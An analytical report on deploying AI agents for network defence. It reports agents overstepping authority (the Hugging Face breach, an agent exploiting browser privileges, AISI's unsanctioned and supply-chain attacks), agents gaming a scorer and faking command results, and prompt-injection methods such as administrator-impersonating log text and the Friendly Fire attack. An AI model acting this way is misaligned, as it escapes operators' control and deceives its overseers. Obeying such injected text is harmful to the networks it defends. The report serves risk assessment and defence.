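OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. The agents lacked the safeguards that its customers' agents have, many had impossible tasks, and they could encourage each other. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions that OpenAI supplies to customers could reduce that rate more than 100-fold. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked.

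This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. *AI Insider Risk*, a separate paper, advises caution about company claims that nobody has independently verified, because technology companies fund much of the research on AI safety.

Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for an agent that works constantly. Suppose an unguarded agent would exceed its authority in one task out of 20, and better instructions cut this to one in 2,000. If the agent handled 1,000 alerts a day, it would still exceed its authority about once every two days. Whether that mattered would depend on what the agent could do each time.

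A defensive agent might also run without some of these safeguards. It needs to understand attacks and sometimes reproduce them, and filters that block dangerous cyber work can hinder this, so an operator might have good reasons to ask for a version without those filters. OpenAI's reassuring results would then apply only to the safeguards that remained.

Defensive agents will also get impossible tasks. In the Australian example, an organisation collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers. An agent asked whether an intruder had reached the other two couldn't tell from those logs. A careful analyst would report the gap, but an agent trained to keep going might look for another way into the servers.

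OpenAI found a small example of this in its training records. It had told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had unrestricted privileges, and used them to change the time. Training rewarded the agent for succeeding, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

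### Other incidents and two British tests

Agents have also breached organisations other than Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

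A list of incidents can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, come closer. During a cyber evaluation in July, AISI found 19 separate unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the others. Some targeted real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

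AISI made misbehaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and disabling the developers' cyber filters. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* notes that AISI also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real and when it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that thinks its actions aren't real may be more willing to break the rules.

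The result is still relevant to network defence despite both points. An operator would often have to give a defensive agent the real connections and few restrictions on cyber work that made the test risky. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that knows it isn't. AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistence in pursuing its assigned objective, according to IT Brief UK. AISI also warned that capable agents with privileged access could cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope, according to Dunton in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

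AISI's second test, published on 28 September, was entirely simulated. It examined whether agents would attack targets outside their assignment through the supply chain, by tampering with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

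The newer model was more than four times as likely to do this, even though newer models had become much less likely to commit blackmail in Anthropic's scenarios. This suggests that a developer can largely eliminate one kind of misbehaviour without eliminating others, though one comparison between two models from the same company can't establish a trend. Operators shouldn't assume that upgrading an agent to a newer model will make it safer.

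### Exceeding authority and planning a takeover

In the incidents whose causes investigators have described, the agents exceeded their authority because doing so seemed to help them achieve the goal they had been given, or at least get a passing score for it. To plan the seizure of a defence network, by contrast, an agent would need an aim of its own that lasted from one task to the next. It would also have to behave well until an opportunity came and hide its intentions from its supervisors.

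The July agents did some things that such a plan would require. They coordinated for days and divided the work among themselves, and one agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a successor. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. These agents had taken no part in the earlier break-in.

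But their behaviour doesn't look like a secret campaign for control. Their activity was heavy enough to cause an outage. Many agents tried to deceive the automated scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results, but the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. METR seldom found agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. In some of the clearest examples, agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. At least one important coordinator appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack didn't help with its task.

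One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. This concern is reasonable because more capable agents might leave less evidence. An agent that hid a plan well would also be unlikely to appear in a list of incidents, so the absence of a known takeover plot is only weak evidence that no agent would attempt one. There is much stronger evidence that agents will exceed their authority to finish a task.

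An agent can cause serious harm on a defence network without planning a takeover. In the accounts-office example, suppose the agent has orders to contain the intrusion but no permission to touch the payroll server, which the intruder may have reached. It finds an administrator's password in an old log and uses it to disconnect the server. The agent is still trying to stop the intruder, but it has taken an authority that its operator deliberately withheld. If it does the same on a network that supports a military operation, the operation could lose a server it relies on, even though the agent meant well.

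The Army's experience has been better so far. Lieutenant General Eubank said that none of its agents had strayed. This is compatible with the tests, because they have worked under close supervision and without commercial frontier models. He also said that the command treats each agent like a new human operator who is "only allowed to do so much", according to The Vanguard USA.

He did not say how many tasks the agents had completed. An agent that strayed in one task out of 1,000 would have about a 74 percent chance of finishing 300 tasks without straying. A clean record also depends partly on what the Army's supervisors notice and how they interpret it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in June and judged that the test could continue.

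### Does a capable agent need official access?

The July attack seems to support the objection that official access adds little to what a capable model could do without it. The agents had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, yet they gained control of several groups of servers within days.

The objection depends on how likely an agent would be to gain control without official access. If a misaligned agent had a 95 percent chance of breaking into a network from outside, official access could add at most 5 percentage points to its chance of gaining control. If it had a 30 percent chance of breaking in, official access could add up to 70 points.

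The risk of detection at each step adds up quickly. If a break-in takes five steps and the agent has an 80 percent chance of getting through each one unnoticed, its chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent.

Ten independent attempts would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 98 percent, which is why large numbers of agents are worrying. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a defender who noticed the first could change passwords, fix the flaw and watch more closely for the second.

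At Hugging Face, the agents had to work together for several days and exploit several previously unknown software flaws to get as far as they did. The attack also depended on access that people had given out or left exposed. The agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and the minimal permissions they needed to install a package also let them leave messages there for each other. One agent then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Limits on permissions still made some difference after the break-in. When one agent used a compromised server's credentials to look for further secrets, the system refused the request.

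The July agents gave misleading descriptions to some of their malicious files, but their activity still set off alarms. An authorised defensive agent wouldn't need to disguise a command to isolate 50 computers, because the command would look like a response to an attack.

The main obstacle to an agent reaching a network with no ordinary internet connection is that isolation. A government removes the obstacle when it installs an agent there, and the agent may then be able to reach many other connected networks. Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that about 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries highly classified intelligence. He warned that without clear limits on autonomous systems, the actions of one could spread across every connected network, according to ExecutiveGov.

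The objection also assumes a determined adversary that will find a way in whatever its operator does, but the July agents behaved more like opportunists. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But METR identified 533 agents that were already using the shared message board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Opportunity made a very large difference, and official access would give a defensive agent many more opportunities.

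Withholding access won't always make an agent safer, though. Many of the July agents began looking for ways out because they couldn't do their tasks with the tools they had. A defensive agent ordered to stop an intrusion but not permitted to act would be in a similar position. Its operator would need to tell it that reporting the problem to a person counts as finishing the job.

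## Whether someone else could take the agent over

An outsider may be able to redirect a defensive agent without breaking into it, because the agent's job includes reading what attackers have written. In the accounts-office example, the intruder tries to log in to a dozen servers, and each server records the user name typed. If the intruder types an instruction instead of a name, an agent that later reads those records may obey it.

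Network defence is unusually vulnerable to this kind of prompt injection. An attacker who wants to mislead an agent that reads web pages has to get it to visit the right page. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker on a network can skip this step, because the defender's own software delivers the injected text by recording every attempt. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it, and the sender needs no password or inside access.

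### Why models confuse data with instructions

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or put labels around untrusted text, but the labels are more text for the model to interpret.

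The centre calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's remedy of passing along only the rights a customer already has could limit what a confused model can do, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from confusing it. According to the post, as quoted by CyberScoop, prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The Record reports that the post also calls it a residual risk that organisations must manage through design and operation, which might mean using models for fewer things.

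This argument explains why the flaw persists, but not how often an attack would work, since a model that followed only one in a million hostile instructions would still have the flaw.

### A test with hostile log entries

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often hostile text in log entries manipulates GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each test they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added hostile text to one field in each of those 120. The model then labelled each entry as harmless or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a response.

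Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. Text presented as coming from a security administrator produced that label 68 percent of the time when the model had no special protection. Fake formatting that made the entry appear to end with a harmless verdict distorted 96 percent of summaries. Those summaries rarely labeled the event harmless explicitly. Instead, they left out the attack, played it down or described it as needing no response, so software that checked only for explicit wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst who relied on such a summary to decide whether to isolate a machine could make the wrong decision without seeing the evidence.

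The researchers also tried three simple defences. One labelled each field as untrusted data, another added a filter for suspicious phrases to those labels, and the third combined the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers. The third lowered the average attack success rate the most, from 26.6 to 11.8 percent. That average includes attacks that almost never work, and a real attacker would choose one that does. The table compares the average with the most effective attack on each task.

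| Defence | Labelling events | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average of all attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Labels and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

With fixed answers, the best attack still succeeded on 20 to 38 percent of entries. When the model labelled events, the best attack succeeded about twice as often with fixed answers as with labelled fields alone.

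How much these rates matter depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an intrusion leaves five log entries and hostile text hides each one 33 percent of the time. If the results were independent, the attacker would hide all five only about 0.4 percent of the time. But an attacker who wanted the agent to isolate a healthy server would need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance, 20 independent attempts would give

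1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The same text tends to affect the same model in the same way, so an attacker who finds wording that works may be able to hide everything.

GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may well resist these particular phrases. It also couldn't search for more evidence or take any action. An agent that can search might find the intrusion in a second set of logs, but it would also read more attacker-written text. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents start from one alert and search a working SIEM platform for evidence. The benchmark is designed to measure how reliably agents judge alerts, but adding hostile text to the logs could help show whether searching makes them safer.

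An operator would need to run such a test on the model it plans to use. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92 percent of the time, but the real rate was zero.

### Friendly Fire

More recent evidence comes from agents that can act. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack they call Friendly Fire. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how it worked against two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (tested with GPT-5.5).

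The task was to check somebody else's code for security flaws, which both companies advertise as a use for their agents. Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program and files that made the program look like a routine security checker. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agent read the files, judged that the checker would help with the review, and ran it. This let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer (remote code execution).

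Several safeguards failed. Both agents were in modes where a second AI system screens commands and asks a person about the risky ones, but that system let the program run without asking anyone. The agents had also inspected the program beforehand. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, and Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the official library, but they still ran it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the code contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

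Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes, so buying an agent from a different company might not help. They repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gave no success rate. They stopped once they could run commands, and didn't try to escape from a sandbox or spread to other machines. The Hacker News' *Friendly Fire* (2026) notes that the attack needs an autonomous mode in which the agent approves its own commands. A defensive agent with response authority might well run in that mode, and if it investigated the accounts-office computer, it would have to examine whatever files the intruder had left there.

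Someone has already tried a similar attack outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found planted instructions for coding agents on a customer's computer. In the firm's tests, Codex followed them and installed malware in more than 90 percent of attempts. Claude Code was less susceptible, but about half the time it followed a different file written by the firm and sent the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. The researchers then used the token to take over the account. Forever sells software that blocks such attacks, so independent tests would be useful.

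The planted file was long and dull, like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the agent would have refused a short request to install the package. In the log experiment, likewise, blunt orders failed and imitations of routine office text worked. A developer who tested an agent only against blunt orders would have too much confidence in it.

AI Now told both companies about Friendly Fire, although it fell outside their rules for reporting security flaws. Neither had replied when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* covered the research. OpenAI did respond to a related finding from NVIDIA's security testers, who showed that a malicious software library could make Codex alter a program and leave the change out of its summary. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond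 that of using a compromised library. That conclusion is reasonable for NVIDIA's attack, because a malicious library can already run its own code. It is less convincing for Friendly Fire, where the agent ran the malicious program because someone had asked for a security check, and nothing in the library's own code ran it.

Automatic screening can hinder recovery. In an August 2026 case that Willison discusses, Claude Code's screening system allowed malware to start. The agent then detected the compromise, but the screening blocked the command that would have stopped the malware. Defensive agents often need to run commands that look destructive, so stricter screening could block more of the response as well as more of the attack.

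### Stolen credentials and poisoned models

An attacker can bypass the model by stealing the agent's credentials, the secret keys or tokens it uses to identify itself to other systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that this can happen when organisations never change credentials, share them between agents or protect them badly. The attacker could then send commands straight to the firewall, and the model's training to refuse harmful requests would make no difference.

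Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data that a developer uses to train a model. Hermann, the DISA official who worries about poisoning, wants defensive AI that learns from the Pentagon's own cyber data, according to MeriTalk. Intruders produce some of that data, so a patient one could repeat a harmless-looking pattern for months until the system learned to treat it as normal, and then use it in an attack.

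An attacker can get in more quickly when an agent keeps notes between tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Thinker to Society* that an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory that stays dormant, gets past immediate safety checks and affects later decisions. Agents that work together can also pass harmful instructions to one another.

The model itself may change after an operator has tested it. An attacker could tamper with an update, or with a package that the agent downloads while working. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, raises a simpler possibility, that someone at an AI company could replace a widely used model with a version that has different instructions or different weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The note's author suspects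 that leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent this. A government could reduce its exposure by checking that the model it runs is the one it tested.

### Agents that serve one official or faction

Someone could also build a model to serve the wrong person. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

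An agent's loyalty to one person can be open, too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical military system that its developers train to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. On a defence network, a head of state could order such an agent to disable the accounts of people investigating the government. A human analyst could refuse or tell someone. Forethought considers ordinary staff's reluctance to obey such orders an important historical check on power, and an obedient agent would remove that check even if nobody hacked it.

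Forethought mainly worries about a coup, which it says would need AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. It also thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult then. But a defensive agent could do serious harm with much less ability than a coup would need. If it were secretly loyal to a foreign intelligence service, it would only have to ignore that service's intrusions. The service could even put a secret password in a log entry to tell the agent when to do so.

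Researchers differ on how easy a secret loyalty would be to find. Forethought judged in a January 2026 note that behavioural tests could probably catch one. Kwon and colleagues say that people can already take a model that anyone can download and train it to have a secret loyalty that evades such tests. Both claims could be true, because a loyalty that appears only after a secret password is much harder to find than one that affects everything a model does. The password kind is the more immediate worry for a government buying a defensive agent.

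### When the attacker is another AI

The attacker might be a misaligned AI. Forethought lists misaligned AI systems alongside foreign powers and company employees as possible sources of poisoned training data, and notes that they could work together. A misaligned model with no access to a defence network could also try to use an agent that has access, by leaving hostile text where the agent would read it.

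An AI model has already stolen credentials from a security company, though apparently not on purpose. During one of the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the model uploaded malware to a public registry of Python software, and the security company downloaded it, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic had given the model a fictional target and blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company that set up the test. Anthropic found the three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Breaches were therefore rare, although a model in a properly sealed test could not have breached anything. The incident is weak evidence about the model's aims, but it shows that malware from an AI model can compromise a security company.

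Some measures against takeover are therefore also useful against a misaligned agent. Replacing an agent's credentials every hour, for instance, would hinder both a human thief and a misaligned model. But the overlap is only partial. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* distinguishes agents that attackers exploit from agents that act as attackers themselves. Filtering hostile text out of the logs would protect an agent from exploitation, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose own aims were harmful.

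### The dispute over deployment

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It believes developers can't fix prompt injection within the model, and tired or hurried human supervisors can't make up for it. Its advice even covers agents that can't act, if they read untrusted data and people use their output to make security decisions. That would rule out many assistants that only summarise alerts.

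This position assumes that defenders can manage without agents. AI Now described claims about AI's offensive abilities as "yet-to-be-substantiated", so it saw little need to accept new risks to counter them. Its paper came out days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack makes AI's offensive abilities harder to doubt, but it is also a reason to worry about giving agents privileged access.

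The Australian-led guidance, from agencies across the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, allows agents for low-risk tasks and suggests looking at other solutions, including dropping work that has little value. This assumes that an organisation can tell which tasks are low-risk and has another way to do the rest. Telling which tasks are low-risk can be hard. In the log experiment, hostile text disrupted summarising alerts more than any other task, although summarising sounds harmless.

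Pentagon officials who favour agents assume that a defence without them would be too slow against AI attackers. Hermann shares AI Now's fear that adversaries could hijack the systems, but he expects the department can become confident enough to use them. "Will it be perfect? Probably not," he said of letting AI-written response rules take effect without approval, adding that the department would have to learn. The Army is taking a similar risk by funding Project Griffin.

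AI Now's argument is strongest against an agent that reads attacker-written text and can run any command. Its case for a complete ban is weaker, because Friendly Fire tested the judgement of the models and their AI screening systems, not controls outside them. AI Now cites published examples to argue that sandboxes have flaws too, but its attack didn't have to defeat a firewall or an identity service that would refuse the agent's request.

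The disagreement depends on how likely a takeover of the agent is and how much damage it would do. Suppose an agent would cut the serious intrusions on a network from ten a year to four. If a takeover would do as much damage as 100 intrusions, the agent is worth having only if the chance of a takeover is below 6 percent a year. If it would do only as much damage as 10 intrusions, the threshold rises to 60 percent. AI Now, the Five Eyes agencies and Hermann argue their positions without estimates of this kind. An operator can't easily predict how often attackers will succeed, but it has much more control over how much damage they could do, because it decides what the agent can reach.

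## Working out how much a captured agent could reach

A captured agent's reach is everything it could damage, control or copy before someone stopped it. An operator can estimate this without knowing how capture would happen, because the agent's permissions limit its reach however it is captured. Some companies have started to think about human attackers in a similar way. In TechTarget's *CIOs must now model war as an enterprise risk*, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps describes organisations that used to focus on the type of attacker and now ask "what level of control leads to destructive impact".

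### Listing what the agent can do

The operator starts by listing every action the agent can take. The list should come from the permissions on the agent's accounts, because a description of its job will often omit some of these actions. For example, the security consultancy HALOCK points out that the Help Desk Operator role in Microsoft's Intune includes permission to wipe devices remotely. An operator that gave an agent this role to handle routine support requests would also let it erase laptops.

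For each action, the operator then records which systems it reaches, how fast the agent can repeat it, whether staff can undo it, and who could notice and stop it.

An agency needs an accurate inventory of its systems to find out which ones an action reaches. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called this one of the most fundamental questions in security, according to GovCIO's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*. If the inventory leaves out 5,000 computers, the estimate of reach will leave them out too.

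The estimate should use the fastest rate at which the tool accepts requests, even if the agent normally works slowly, because someone who stole the agent's credentials could send requests without waiting for the model.

The table shows part of such a list for an invented ministry with 40,000 computers. All the numbers are made up.

| Action | What it reaches | Top speed | Can staff undo it? | Who could notice and stop it? |
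|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | Records from 40,000 computers | Continuous | No, once someone has copied them | Possibly nobody, since reading logs is the agent's job |
| Isolate a computer | 40,000 computers | 400 a minute | Yes, but work stops in the meantime | Help desk, after about 30 minutes |
| Wipe a computer | 40,000 computers | 400 a minute | Only if backups exist | Help desk, after about 30 minutes |
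| Disable an account | 45,000 accounts | 400 a minute | Yes, if an administrator can still log in | Help desk, after about 30 minutes |
| Edit a detection rule | Alerts for the whole ministry | One edit may be enough | Yes, but not the attacks it hid | An analyst who happens to check the rule |
| Create an administrator account | Everything an administrator controls | One account may be enough | Only if staff find the account | Identity team, perhaps the next day |

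An agent that can edit detection rules or create accounts can extend its reach indirectly. A hurried reviewer could rate both actions as minor because they may do no immediate damage. But an agent that triggers fewer alerts has more time to act, and one with an administrator's account has powers its operator never meant to grant. The new account may also keep working after staff shut the agent down. An operator that lets an agent create administrator accounts should therefore assess it as if it were already an administrator.

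### A ceiling on the number of devices

For actions that affect devices one by one, a simple formula gives the worst case. Let N be the number of devices the agent can reach, r the number it can affect per minute, and T the number of minutes until someone stops it. The most devices it can affect is

min(N, r × T),

which means the smaller of the two numbers. In the invented ministry, N is 40,000, r is 400 and T is 30, so a captured agent could wipe at most 400 × 30 = 12,000 computers.

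If the agent could wipe 4,000 computers a minute, it would wipe all 40,000 in ten minutes, and the help desk would be 20 minutes too late. To keep the loss to 12,000, staff would have to stop the agent within three minutes.

The rate is measured in devices rather than requests. A single Intune bulk wipe can cover up to 100 devices, so 40 requests a minute would be enough to reach 4,000.

T is usually the hardest number to estimate. It includes the time people need to notice a problem, work out that the agent is responsible, and cut off its access. The ministry might allow ten minutes for each step. That could be optimistic, given how long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

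The agent's other permissions can also make T longer. Suppose the captured agent begins at midnight by switching off the alert for mass wiping, and nobody notices until staff arrive eight hours later. It would have time for 400 × 480 = 192,000 wipes, almost five times as many as it needed. The ministry should base T on signals that the agent can't alter, such as phone calls from people whose computers have stopped working, and should assume the attack comes at the worst hour.

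The result is an upper limit, not a forecast. Some commands will fail, and an agent acting only to finish its task may disconnect one server and leave the rest alone. A spy who had taken over the agent might change nothing, in which case the formula doesn't help and the first row of the table matters most.

A ceiling can also make any powerful tool look unacceptable. The ministry's human administrators may already be able to wipe all 40,000 computers, yet nobody proposes removing them. Giving an agent the same power would add another way for that damage to happen, but the worst case would be worse only if the agent could act faster or for longer before anyone stopped it. The ceiling is most useful for comparing sets of permissions and for judging whether a takeover would do as much damage as ten ordinary intrusions or a hundred.

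### When a few machines control the rest

The formula treats every device as equally important, which can badly understate the harm. Many organisations rely on a small number of domain controllers, servers that check who is logging in and what they may use. Suppose the invented ministry has 12 of them. At 400 devices a minute, an agent could isolate all 12 in less than two seconds. That would be 0.03 percent of the ministry's 40,000 devices, but much of the ministry might be unable to log in.

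An agent that took control of those servers could do more than one that disconnected them, because it could decide who gets access to everything else. *Active Directory Oversight Needs Improvement* (2018), by TIGTA, the watchdog for the US tax service (IRS), warned that weaknesses in the Microsoft system that manages the IRS's user accounts could give unauthorised people access to critical servers, applications and account management.

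Nobody can react in two seconds, so faster staff can't solve this problem. The operator needs to list these machines separately and record what depends on each one.

The accounts of the people who would respond to an attack belong on the same list. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes how an infrastructure engineer, Daniel Rhyne, turned against his employer in November 2023. Investigators found that he had scheduled tasks to change the local administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations, and the passwords of 301 user accounts. Other tasks were set to delete 13 administrator accounts, which belonged to the people best placed to undo the rest of the damage.

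Rhyne demanded about $750,000 and received 32 months in prison. The figures describe what he planned, and the FBI's complaint doesn't establish that he locked every computer, but his colleagues did find that the other administrator accounts were gone. His scheduled tasks also matter for T, because a task can run after the person or agent that created it has lost access.

### The Stryker attack

The March 2026 attack on Stryker is a useful check on the method. People carried it out without any AI agent, but they used a management system much like the ones that defensive agents may control.

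The attackers reportedly began with indirect reach. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, they compromised an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft environment. They then issued the wipe commands from the new account. McCann adds that analysts found no breach of Intune itself. An inventory that listed only the wipe command would have missed the ability to create a Global Administrator, which gave the attackers control of everything else.

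The attackers claim to have affected more than 200,000 devices, but an anonymous source told the news site BleepingComputer that the number was nearly 80,000. Many outlets have repeated one figure or the other, which can make both look better supported than they are. For example, The Record's *Stryker says malware was involved in recent cyberattack as production lines reopen* gives the attackers' number as fact. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) contain no count of devices.

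The lower figure is more believable. Stryker employs just over 53,000 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), so 80,000 devices would be about 1.5 per employee and 200,000 would be almost four. The higher figure is possible for a company with factories and many servers, but the only evidence for it is the attackers' claim.

The same anonymous source put the wipe commands between about 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, according to the security company Specops. That gives an average of

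80,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 444 devices a minute,

which is close to the rate in the invented ministry. If someone had stopped the attackers after 30 minutes at that rate, they would have wiped about 13,300 devices, a sixth of the total. The true rate may have been higher. McCann reports that the commands went to every device tied to Stryker's Intune system, so the attackers may have stopped because they had run out of devices. It was also the middle of the night for the company's American staff, when T is likely to be longest.

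Stryker's N included devices that the company didn't own. Mishcon de Reya reports that employees who had enrolled their personal phones for work lost their own data. Stryker said the attack stayed within its internal Microsoft environment and didn't affect products that ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud. One of those products, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's identity service to log people in. Stryker said the attack hadn't affected that service either, but an operator should look for dependencies like this when working out how much an agent could reach.

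A count of wiped devices leaves out much of the harm. The attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing and shipping, and delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. As a precaution, some hospitals also disconnected from Stryker's services, including LifeNet, which paramedics use to send heart readings ahead to the hospital. Stryker said LifeNet was working normally, so those hospitals lost a service the attackers hadn't touched. The Record reports that, according to American prosecutors, the disruption in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions.

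Someone who captured an agent with permission to wipe devices could do the same damage without first compromising an administrator's account, unless the operator required a second administrator to approve wipes.

Stryker's investigation also shows how long it can take to understand an intrusion. The company said for days that it had found no malware. On 23 March, 12 days after the attack, it reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity. An operator that relies on staff to spot a captured agent quickly should allow for the possibility that the agent, or whoever controls it, is hiding evidence.

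### The CrowdStrike outage

A mistake by the security company CrowdStrike did far more widespread damage. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and regularly sends it new detection rules. On 19 July 2024 the company released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. The outage grounded flights, took television broadcasts off air and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers, according to Fortune (2024).

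The fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the software on each computer supplied 20 items for the rules to check, but one new rule required a 21st. The software tried to read past the end of its list, and because part of it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the rule because that program was also written for 21 items. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st place, so neither testing nor four previous releases had exposed the problem.

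The CrowdStrike outage shows why detection rules shouldn't be listed as harmless among an agent's actions. A bad rule can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but it can also disable the computers it is supposed to protect, as this one did. Nobody had captured anything in this case, and CrowdStrike describes these rules as separate from the AI in its product.

The outage also shows when the rate in the formula stops being useful. CrowdStrike published a single file, and about 8.5 million computers that were online collected it and crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, which gives an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. If an agent can publish a rule to every computer at once, its operator should assume that it can reach all N of them before anyone reacts. CrowdStrike later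 said it would release such updates in stages. If it had sent the file to a random 1 percent of those computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Withdrawing the file stopped further crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already failed. Staff often had to apply the fix to each one by hand, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike said about 99 percent of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. An operator judging whether staff can undo an action therefore needs to consider both whether they can cancel the command and how long restoring service would take.

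The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the effects were broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Like the 12 servers in the invented ministry, these machines mattered more than their number suggests.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is stronger evidence about error than about capture. CrowdStrike wanted to stop the damage and withdrew the faulty file in little more than an hour, whereas a captured agent might send the file again or lock out the staff trying to withdraw it. The file also hit whichever computers happened to be online, while an attacker could choose the most valuable ones. Capture could therefore be worse than the outage for an organisation whose computers all ran the software. But an operator that completely trusts its agent's aims still needs to estimate the agent's reach, because CrowdStrike's good intentions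 did not limit how far its mistake spread.

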